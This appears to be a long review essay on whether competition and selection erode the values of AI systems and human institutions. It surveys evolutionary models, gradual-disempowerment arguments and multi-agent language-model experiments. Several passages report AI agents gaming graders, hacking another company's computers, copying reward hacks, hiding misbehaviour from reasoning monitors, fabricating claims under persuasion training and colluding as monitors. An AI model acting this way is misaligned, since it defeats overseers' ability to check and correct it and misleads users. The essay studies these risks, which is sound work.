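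In the Foresight Institute talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Maarten Boudry goes further and calls selfish or power-hungry AI unlikely even in a highly competitive race. He compares AI to dogs that people have bred to be friendly. His co-author, Simon Friederich, may disagree, since Boudry describes him as much more worried about AI.

Boudry takes evolution seriously as a possible source of danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he contrasts it with a more common argument for AI risk, that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. He calls the assumptions behind that argument contested, but considers Darwinian selection a proven way to make selfish creatures that works as well in computers as in living things. He and Hendrycks therefore agree that AI could evolve to be selfish, but disagree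 about whether people will keep control of the selection.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with living things. An animal has to keep finding food and avoiding danger, and it descends from ancestors that did. A chatbot does nothing to keep itself running and stops if the power fails. Users keep the technologies that serve them, so Heylighen expects AI to be submissive. He worries about flattery, because a system that always agrees can reinforce people's delusions or encourage them to harm themselves.

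Some evidence suggests that users reward this fault. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to mislead users, or to replace their judgement with the AI's, got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the worse answer higher. Developers use ratings and scores like these in training, so they may accidentally train models to flatter. The ratings also miss later regret, which some users felt after sending messages that the AI had written for them.

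Flattery also fits Hendrycks's argument. He lists both being useful and appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread, and he mentions AIs that say what users want to hear. A chatbot that gains users by pleasing them in ways that harm them is selfish by his definition. The critics instead dispute the step from pleasing people to overpowering them.

Heylighen sees nothing in how people select or train AI that would give it a desire for control. That claim seems too strong. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. They didn't need an animal's instinct for dominance to do this. Training a system to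 get good scores can be quite different from training it to be useful, because it can teach the system to interfere with whatever produces the scores.

### How breeders could lose control

Dog breeding works because the breeder can see whether a dog bites, decides which dogs have puppies, and is free to reject a good hunter with a bad temper. AI developers could lose any of these advantages.

The people selecting AI systems could become unable to tell good behaviour from bad. Lo and Zhao point to an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. People who can't detect this are selecting for models that hide misbehaviour well.

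Developers could also lose control over which systems multiply, for instance if AIs designed their successors with little supervision or ran copies of themselves on computers nobody had assigned to them. Defenders of the breeding analogy acknowledge this danger. An article from Human Progress argues that well-designed AI can make people safer, but warns against creating systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments.

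A multipolar trap threatens the last advantage most directly. A developer who rejects a profitable but manipulative system may lose customers to a competitor who keeps it, just as a fish farmer who runs his filter loses out to one who doesn't. The worse systems would spread even if every developer chose carefully.

How likely the market is to select for selfish AI systems depends on who their bad behaviour harms. Companies don't want an AI accountant that cheats them, so the market favours honesty in that case. But a company might be happy with an AI that misleads regulators or other companies' customers. The breeding analogy is therefore most reassuring when buyers bear the harm themselves.

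### A model in which helping people works as insurance

Lo and Zhao, who work at MIT, asked when selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping puts it at some disadvantage. Their model contains many AI "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share an AI model or training method form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes about three months to a year.

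In each generation, an instance can either serve people, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have spent on multiplying, or spend everything on multiplying. Lo and Zhao call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. Each lineage has an inherited tendency to do one or the other.

If aligned AIs make humanity richer, and richer people run more AI, self-directed lineages benefit as much as aligned ones without contributing, so the extra wealth doesn't help alignment spread. Similarly, clean water in the fish farmers' lake benefits even the farmers who don't filter their waste. Selection favours alignment only if people give something extra to the lineages that help them.

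The simplest way is to pay them. Let *B* be the reward, as a fraction of what an instance normally earns, and let *s* be the chance that people judge an instance correctly. Selection favours complete alignment if:

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

If helping costs 10 percent and people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough to offset that cost. This resembles an ordinary market, in which customers pay for the systems that serve them, and is the model's most hopeful result. It requires people to reward what actually benefits them, and the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that they sometimes don't.

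Even without rewards, alignment can survive as a kind of insurance. Occasionally a disaster, such as a flaw in shared software or a power failure, hits every instance in a lineage at once, and people repair the ones they think have helped them. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each generation, and let *a* be the lineage's own capacity for repair, divided by what people can provide. The share of aligned actions that selection favours is then:

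*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

If this is negative, selection favours no alignment. The table assumes a 2 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent cost.

| How often people judge correctly | AI's own repair capacity, relative to humans' | Share of aligned actions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
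| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

In the top row, a lineage that never helped anyone would grow fastest until the first disaster and then disappear, because nobody would repair it. A lineage that uses a fifth of its actions to help people grows a little more slowly but survives. Alignment stops being an advantage, however, if people judge correctly only 85 percent of the time or if AI can do even a fifth as much repair as people can.

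Lo and Zhao describe several ways for it to disappear:

- AI systems can invest in repairing themselves. Once this gives more protection for the same cost than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from one to the other.
- The number of AI instances can outgrow a fixed supply of human help, so that each gets less of it. If AI can keep growing without that help, alignment eventually disappears for good, even if the technology never improves.
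- People can stop checking. Checking takes effort, and well-behaved AI may benefit those who check no more than those who don't. Lo and Zhao model this as evolution among humans, which would be slow, but companies and governments could neglect the job for the same reason within a few years.

Partial alignment may also not be enough for people to survive. In a set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of disasters, human growth and AI alignment had begun to reinforce each other within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. In many of the others, AI grew too fast and the human population headed towards zero. AI that couldn't repair itself at all was less dangerous, because it declined along with the people it depended on.

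Punishing disobedience favors genuinely obedient AI systems only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Suppose obeying reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking obedience by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent, and inspectors are wrong 10 percent of the time. Genuine obedience does best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. Disobedience is worth the risk if the penalty is smaller, while a larger one removes so many copies of obedient systems by mistake that the fakers, which inspectors never catch, overtake them.

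The gains from control can also disappear quickly once the control ends. If helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5 percent per generation and people treat all systems alike, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

The insurance result depends on the questionable assumption that instances in a lineage act independently. Copies of one model may well behave alike, and if they all did the same thing at the same time, a mixed strategy would bring no benefit and selection would generally favour either complete alignment or none. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *p*, *s* or *a*.

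### A model of bargaining with an AI that needs less and less

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what people could get from an AI by bargaining. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without human help. An AI that cared nothing for people would therefore gain 1 − *θ* from their cooperation and would never give them more than that in return.

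Suppose AI makes resources so productive that people need only 20 percent of them to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without people as with them, it would be willing to give up as much as 30 percent, so there is a deal that leaves both sides better off. If it could produce 85 percent as much without them, it would give up at most 15 percent, so there is no such deal. Whether there is a deal depends on how much the AI needs people and not directly on how capable it is, because greater capability raises what it can produce with people and without them in the same proportion.

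People could also get a better deal if they could harm the AI when talks failed. If they could destroy 10 percent of its potential output, an AI at 85 percent independence would give up to 25 percent instead of 15, which is enough. But this threat weakens if the AI's output grows and people's ability to do damage doesn't.

People may not get a good deal from an AI even if one is possible. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks broke down, and by then the AI might have outbid them for land and energy. An AI in a strong enough position could offer people less than they had before it existed, and they would still be better off accepting than refusing.

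Once an AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they depend on how much it cares about their welfare. Mohseni represents this by a weight between 0 and 1. If its capability is *κ*, people need a share *x* of resources, and their welfare before AI was *b*, the weight has to be at least:

*κx* / (*κx* + *b*)

With *x* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.63, the required weight is 0.76 when *κ* is 10 and 0.97 when *κ* is 100. The numbers depend on the units, as Mohseni points out, but the required weight approaches 1 if the AI can always find a use for more resources. If it can't, or if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight stays lower. An AI that could get everything it wanted without touching anything people own might also leave them alone.

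Salib and Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace by giving AIs property and contract rights has a serious problem. Mohseni argues that the gains from trading with humans shrink to nothing as AI becomes independent, and somebody would then have to enforce the law against it. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

Selection makes it harder to keep AI systems caring about people. An aligned variant leaves some resources to people, while a misaligned one uses them to grow. Misaligned variants spread unless their expected punishment is at least as large as the extra share they keep. If aligned AIs leave people 20 percent of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30 percent of their resources, the expected loss is 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent they gain by leaving people nothing, so misaligned variants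 displace the aligned ones.

Using AIs as monitors adds a tipping point. Suppose the monitors would catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, an expected loss of 40 percent. Misaligned variants then die out while they are rare. But if some monitors are misaligned too and don't report other misaligned variants, the expected loss falls as misalignment spreads. Once misaligned variants make up half the population, the expected loss is 20 percent, and they outcompete the aligned variants from then on.

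Mohseni counts a developer retiring a bad model as a punishment, so this condition also covers breeding. By this test, selection by people protects them, as Boudry and Friederich reply, if it catches enough bad systems and penalizes those systems heavily enough. However, the result assumes that variants grow by keeping resources for themselves. At present, a model spreads mainly because companies choose to run more copies of it. The assumption fits better in a future where AI systems control their own money and computers.

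### Institutions that no longer need people

Tractors and motor vehicles did not harm horses directly, but Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after machines took over their work. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could similarly lose influence over their own institutions, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on their work and thinking. If AI replaces people in these roles, an important reason to keep serving them disappears.

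*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen in the economy, culture and government. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit their weaknesses. Governments become efficient bureaucracies that run on AI and give citizens no working way to take part. These changes reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them. No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and each replacement can make sense to whoever carries it out.

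States offer a partial precedent. As Mohseni mentions, states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, such as some oil producers, tend to be less accountable to them.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, suggest that before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in these teams let the AI make judgements that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even while humans are nominally doing it.

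In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had told a version of this story that he called the production web. Companies begin by using AI to help their managers. The more fully automated ones do better, so the others automate too, and they trade more and more with one another, across mining, construction, computing and other industries. Each is just trying to produce more. By the time people realise that the system as a whole isn't serving them, they depend on it for their basic needs and can't shut it down. It then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

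Critch argued that making each AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, because every company might be getting what it asked for. The problem comes from how the companies interact. His story is close to Hanson's economy of copied minds, except that people may lose their property as well as their wages.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička's main objection to gradual disempowerment is that hardly anyone in the scenario resists. He finds that all of its many feedback loops make the problem worse. Real societies also have feedback that slows change. People organise, form coalitions and demand new laws, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. He regards the scenario as a form of technological determinism, in which technology develops by its own logic and society can only adjust.

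Jedlička also stresses that people react to what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence may act long before it does. He thinks some of the most serious upheavals could come from this reaction, and not only from the AI itself.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, and Kulveit and colleagues' account is weaker for leaving it out. It gives less reason to expect people to win. Jedlička says that the future could branch or reverse, but he doesn't claim that the opposition would succeed, and his list of social mechanisms includes lock-in.

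Opposition might also come too late. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a tax revolt works because the state needs the money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI removes both needs, so people who wait for clear proof that they are losing influence may have little leverage left. If a country acts early, its citizens can vote to keep people in charge of companies and public offices. But if this makes the country poorer or weaker than its rivals, it will be under pressure to drop the restriction unless they adopt it too.

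## Experiments with AI models that compete or copy one another

Hendrycks argued mostly from theory that competition would favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. Researchers have since put language models into small artificial markets, teams and games to see what competitive pressure does to them. The experiments involve three processes that are easy to confuse:

- **Training towards a reward:** developers adjust a model so that it does more of whatever scored well.
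- **Imitation:** an agent copies something it has seen another agent do, while the underlying model stays the same.
- **Selection among variants:** the agents that earn least disappear, and copies of more successful ones replace them. No agent has to learn anything.

Selection is the most directly relevant to long-run value erosion, because it can continue for many generations and removes agents that refuse to compromise. Training matters because it makes lasting changes that selection can spread, and because competing firms choose what to train for. Imitation matters if the copied behaviour lasts beyond the task. If agents copy whoever earns most, as the fish farmers copied Steve, imitation also works much like selection.

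### Training a model to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper named after the god in Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each message, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred.

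El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on new material, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. These are the results for text feedback:

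| Task and model | Win rate after training | Fault | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
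| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe acts also became more common. Rejection fine-tuning had broadly similar effects. Under both methods, the only fault that became less common was invented figures in Llama's social media posts.

The paper counts any number missing from the source as disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. The paper's most striking statistic, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of its other headline comparisons combine results from separate training runs. For instance, the 4.9 percent gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3 percent rise in election disinformation reported alongside it is Qwen's.

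The models also probably did not win by misleading people. After training, only 2.6 percent of Llama's sales pitches contained detected misrepresentation. Even if all of those pitches won, they would explain at most 1.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The dishonesty may be mostly a by-product, unlike in the lake example, where Steve profits because he pollutes.

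Although the simulated audience included characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, it predicted real people's first impressions fairly well. When human participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. But they didn't spend money or receive the products, so they couldn't discover false claims, such as a watch case wrongly described as silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. The results also depend on the simulated audience. When the simulated people were described only by traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but invented election figures didn't.

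The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts. So an instruction to be truthful doesn't reliably prevent training from making a model less truthful. But the experiment is a weak test of what careful developers could achieve, because the training rewarded only popularity and never penalised false claims.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested such penalties in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had small Qwen models prosecute historical trials from London's Old Bailey using a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

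The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, and honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with success. Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate, since the models became worse at recognising their own false claims as training went on. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but a firm that uses the penalties may end up with a less persuasive model than rivals that don't.

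### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

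Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic system marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 percent of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

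Agents seem to have taken a cheat marked as accepted as permission to cheat, but they could also learn from its code how to pass a test that every honest solution failed. Rejecting the cheat removed the permission, but agents could still see the method. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 percent) cheated. The rate was about the same in teams with an empty record, so the reviewer experiment alone doesn't show how much of the cheating was copying.

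Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after its first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent. In smaller teams, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked an earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label.

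Behavior depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every Claude model or every task, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The evidence that cheating lasts is weaker. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the habit could outlast the conversation only through something like a shared memory or the training data for a later model. Vaid leaves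 open whether it would.

### Selection without anyone trying to win

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. Agents that ran out of money were removed. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had a model rewrite that agent's prompt with random variation. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't scheme.

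In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and lost 500 if it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. At the initial average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent that began with 1,000 units would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. The evolved prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

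Nobody in the second market wanted wrong answers, but working through a problem takes tokens, so selecting for low cost also lowered accuracy. To check whether random rewriting had caused the drop, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version that removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67 percent, though the rise could be due to chance.

This is a small-scale example of value erosion. The outcome depends heavily on what buyers pay for, since the same process improved accuracy when mistakes were expensive. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that buyers can't check, and for qualities they may not care about, such as a worker's enjoyment.

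### When cooperation grows instead

Selection can also favour cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. The richest half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies.

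In each model's best run of ten generations, donations grew by an average of 4.35 percent per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but fell by 1.65 percent with GPT-4o. Cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two.

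Selection may not explain all of the growth. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, so the model may tend to make advice kinder when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version with random survival, which could have separated the two effects.

Newer models rank differently on cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Strategies that scored well were more likely to be copied, until one type filled all 12 places. When the types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. They won up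 to 70 percent of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, although an older OpenAI model was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

Aggressive strategies did better when they started with 8 of the 12 places and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random. Even so, they took over more often than expected by chance in only three of the 12 combinations. A type that starts with two thirds of the places would take over in 67 percent of runs by chance, and the highest rate for aggressive strategies was 77 percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

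### Why the size of the group matters

In the prisoner's dilemma, each pair played 1,000 rounds, so a strategy could punish a partner who betrayed it, which is much harder in a large, anonymous group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each told an AI assistant to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The assistants played games about shared resources, and over 2,000 generations users tended to copy the model and instruction of other users who had earned more.

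When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over, and total earnings fell to between 4 and 23 percent of the possible range, depending on the game. In groups of four, earnings stayed between 57 and 91 percent.

In one of the games, contributions to a common pot double in value, and the whole group shares the result equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of its own contribution, but in a group of 64 it gets back only about 3 percent. Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators and do very well, which encourages others to copy them. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of cooperators.

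A thousand fish farms on one lake are much closer to the large groups. Users who copy a selfish setup have given in rather than died out, but they had no way in the simulation to agree on a rule that restrained everyone. The assistants also lacked the ability to communicate and tell one another apart, which the fishers of Alanya relied on to police their rota.

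## Doubts that competition decides which values survive

The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' games could only copy whoever earned more. Real people can also talk, sign contracts and refuse to do things they think are wrong, so some writers doubt that selection is strong enough to decide the future. Others expect selection to end before it has much effect, or think that too little selection would be worse than too much.

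### Whether people escape most traps

Ricón thinks Alexander's argument assumes people are much more selfish than they are. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or objects. Everyone hates the rules but obeys for fear of the others. Ricón points out that these people have families. Somebody could say over dinner that the rules are absurd. Their relatives wouldn't kill them, and each could then sound out a friend. This works only if informers are very rare. If each conversation carries a 1 percent risk of betrayal, the chance that somebody informs within the first hundred conversations is 63 percent.

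Ricón would save the fish farmers' lake with a contract that takes effect only once all thousand owners have signed, after which a court fines anyone who switches off a filter. In Alexander's version, Mike stays out of the pact and earns $999 a month while the others pay for clean water. Under Ricón's contract, the others aren't bound unless Mike signs too, so he earns $700 a month if he signs and nothing if he refuses.

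But requiring every signature gives every owner a veto. Mike could demand $600 a month from each of the others, who would still be $100 better off than with no deal. If two owners tried this, the rest would have no reason to sign. Ricón accepts that an owner might hold out for payment, and leaves the courts to decide whether that owner had a right to pollute.

Ricón also says that it might be enough for people to be 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Suppose this means that an owner counts a neighbour's loss of a dollar as a loss of five cents to himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would keep it on for their sake only if he counted a neighbour's dollar as about 30 cents or more. But if he organises the contract, the others gain a total of $699,300 a month, which is worth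 almost $35,000 a month to him. A little altruism can therefore be enough to get an institution such as this contract set up, even when it is far too weak to keep the filters on without one.

Competitors can also merge. Ricón's example is PayPal, where many people worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com until the two companies combined in 2000. He also cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution rules, though he accepts there is some evidence of one in employment protection.

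Contracts and mergers work well inside a country with courts, but Alexander argues in his essay that a single well-run society would still face competition from everyone outside it, who may destroy it with armies, diseases or cheaper goods. Ricón makes an exception for copied minds and badly designed superintelligence, which he doesn't claim to have an answer to. He thinks we are mostly safe until they arrive. He and Alexander therefore disagree much more about the present than about the long run.

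### What the survival of costly practices shows

Assadi agrees that many practices survive despite seeming to put countries at a disadvantage. For example, many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels makes workers ill. For centuries, political constitutions and the major religions have also kept features that don't seem especially useful in competition.

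He replies that selection may only be on hold, for as long as people live far above subsistence and technology keeps changing too fast for any one set of institutions to win.

A simple calculation supports him. Two centuries is only about eight human generations. If a practice reduced its followers' growth by 5 percent per generation compared with everyone else's, their numbers relative to the rest would fall by only a third in that time. A practice's survival since 1800 is therefore good evidence against very strong selection, but almost no evidence about weak selection over thousands of years.

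A better reason for doubt is that people can plan. Astronomers can spot an approaching asteroid, a threat that natural selection can't prepare a species for. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson consider deliberate choice quite important, compared with blind selection, in how cultures change. But they also argue that humans have evolved culturally to use up resources for short-term gain, so people can still make bad choices about their future.

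### Fixing values before selection can act

Competition needs many generations to select which values survive, and values might stop changing before then. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in an essay for Forethought. He argues that even absolute rulers lost control of the future because they died, their successors disagreed with them and their institutions changed. He thinks advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles to lasting control, perhaps within decades.

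A government that dominated the world could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, and build every police and military robot to obey it. The robots would stop anyone from building robots that didn't obey. If people disagreed about what the constitution meant, they could consult a stored copy of the original AI. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

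Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A dictator who could design his subjects could make them want to obey him, so he wouldn't need secret police. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Moral views may improve partly because young people grow up to disagree with their elders. If parents could choose their children's values, or companies could choose the values of the AIs that do most of the thinking, this source of change might disappear. Adults might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could push more moderate people to do the same with the opinions their neighbours expected them to hold.

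A regime wouldn't need all of these powers at the start. Suppose it can secure itself for 10 years and use that time to find ways of staying in power for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it still has a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty periods, which together last more than ten million years. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

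MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

All this would protect values from erosion, but the values might be terrible. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and could, for example, torture their enemies for fun. A well-meaning ruler could also make a mistake permanent, since nobody could challenge it. Decent people might feel obliged to lock in their values to prevent a later fascist regime, and fascists could reason the same way about liberal democracy.

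Competition would still affect which values became fixed, because somebody has to win before they can lock in their values. If the winner won by dropping every scruple that slowed it down, lock-in would make their loss permanent. If several countries each fixed their own values, selection among them would continue unless all of them could defend themselves indefinitely.

A fixed order also might not last. Assadi mentions Hanson's concern that a world government without competitors might rot, as firms, legal systems and old software seem to. Reloading the original AI would restore its goals but might not keep a vast bureaucracy working.

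### Whether too little selection is the real danger

Competition has also produced much of what people want to protect. Firms win customers by making better products, scientists build reputations by correcting one another, and states copy whatever makes their rivals strong. The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that by 1870 governments all over the world were copying Britain because it was winning.

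Hanson's models of copied workers and racing settlers describe futures with a great deal of selection. Yet in *Our Big Oops* (2025) he argues that the danger at present is too little of it. On his account, cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them, the badly adapted ones die out, and neither their surroundings nor their own norms change too quickly. He thinks all four conditions have got worse:

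| | Three hundred years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One dominant elite culture worldwide |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Surroundings | Population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
| Norms | People were reluctant to change them | People admire activists who change them |

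Hanson exempts technology and business methods, which are improving faster than ever, because one firm can try something new without anyone else's agreement. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as how long to study before having children. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his view that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Because few cultures are left and none are dying, shared norms can drift at random or slip back towards the habits of our forager ancestors, with more leisure and travel and less religion.

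Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* points out that healthy species don't normally decline in times of peace and plenty. It adds that the decline may also be explained by old habits misfiring in new conditions. For example, pensions mean that people no longer need children to support them in old age, and the pursuit of status now leads to many years of education. Hanson thinks weak selection makes such mistakes slower to correct, so a mistake that once took 50 years to fix would now take 275. But he got this figure by asking five language models and taking the middle answer, so it is hardly evidence.

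If these trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that keep to themselves, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), would then take over. He says their populations have been doubling every 20 years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in about 260 years.

### What the experts on cultural evolution reply

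In the 2024 interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Walker asked the two scholars, whose work Hanson builds on, whether low birth rates show that selection among cultures has weakened. Boyd agreed that the world now has little cultural variety, but asked why selection among cultures would favour large families.

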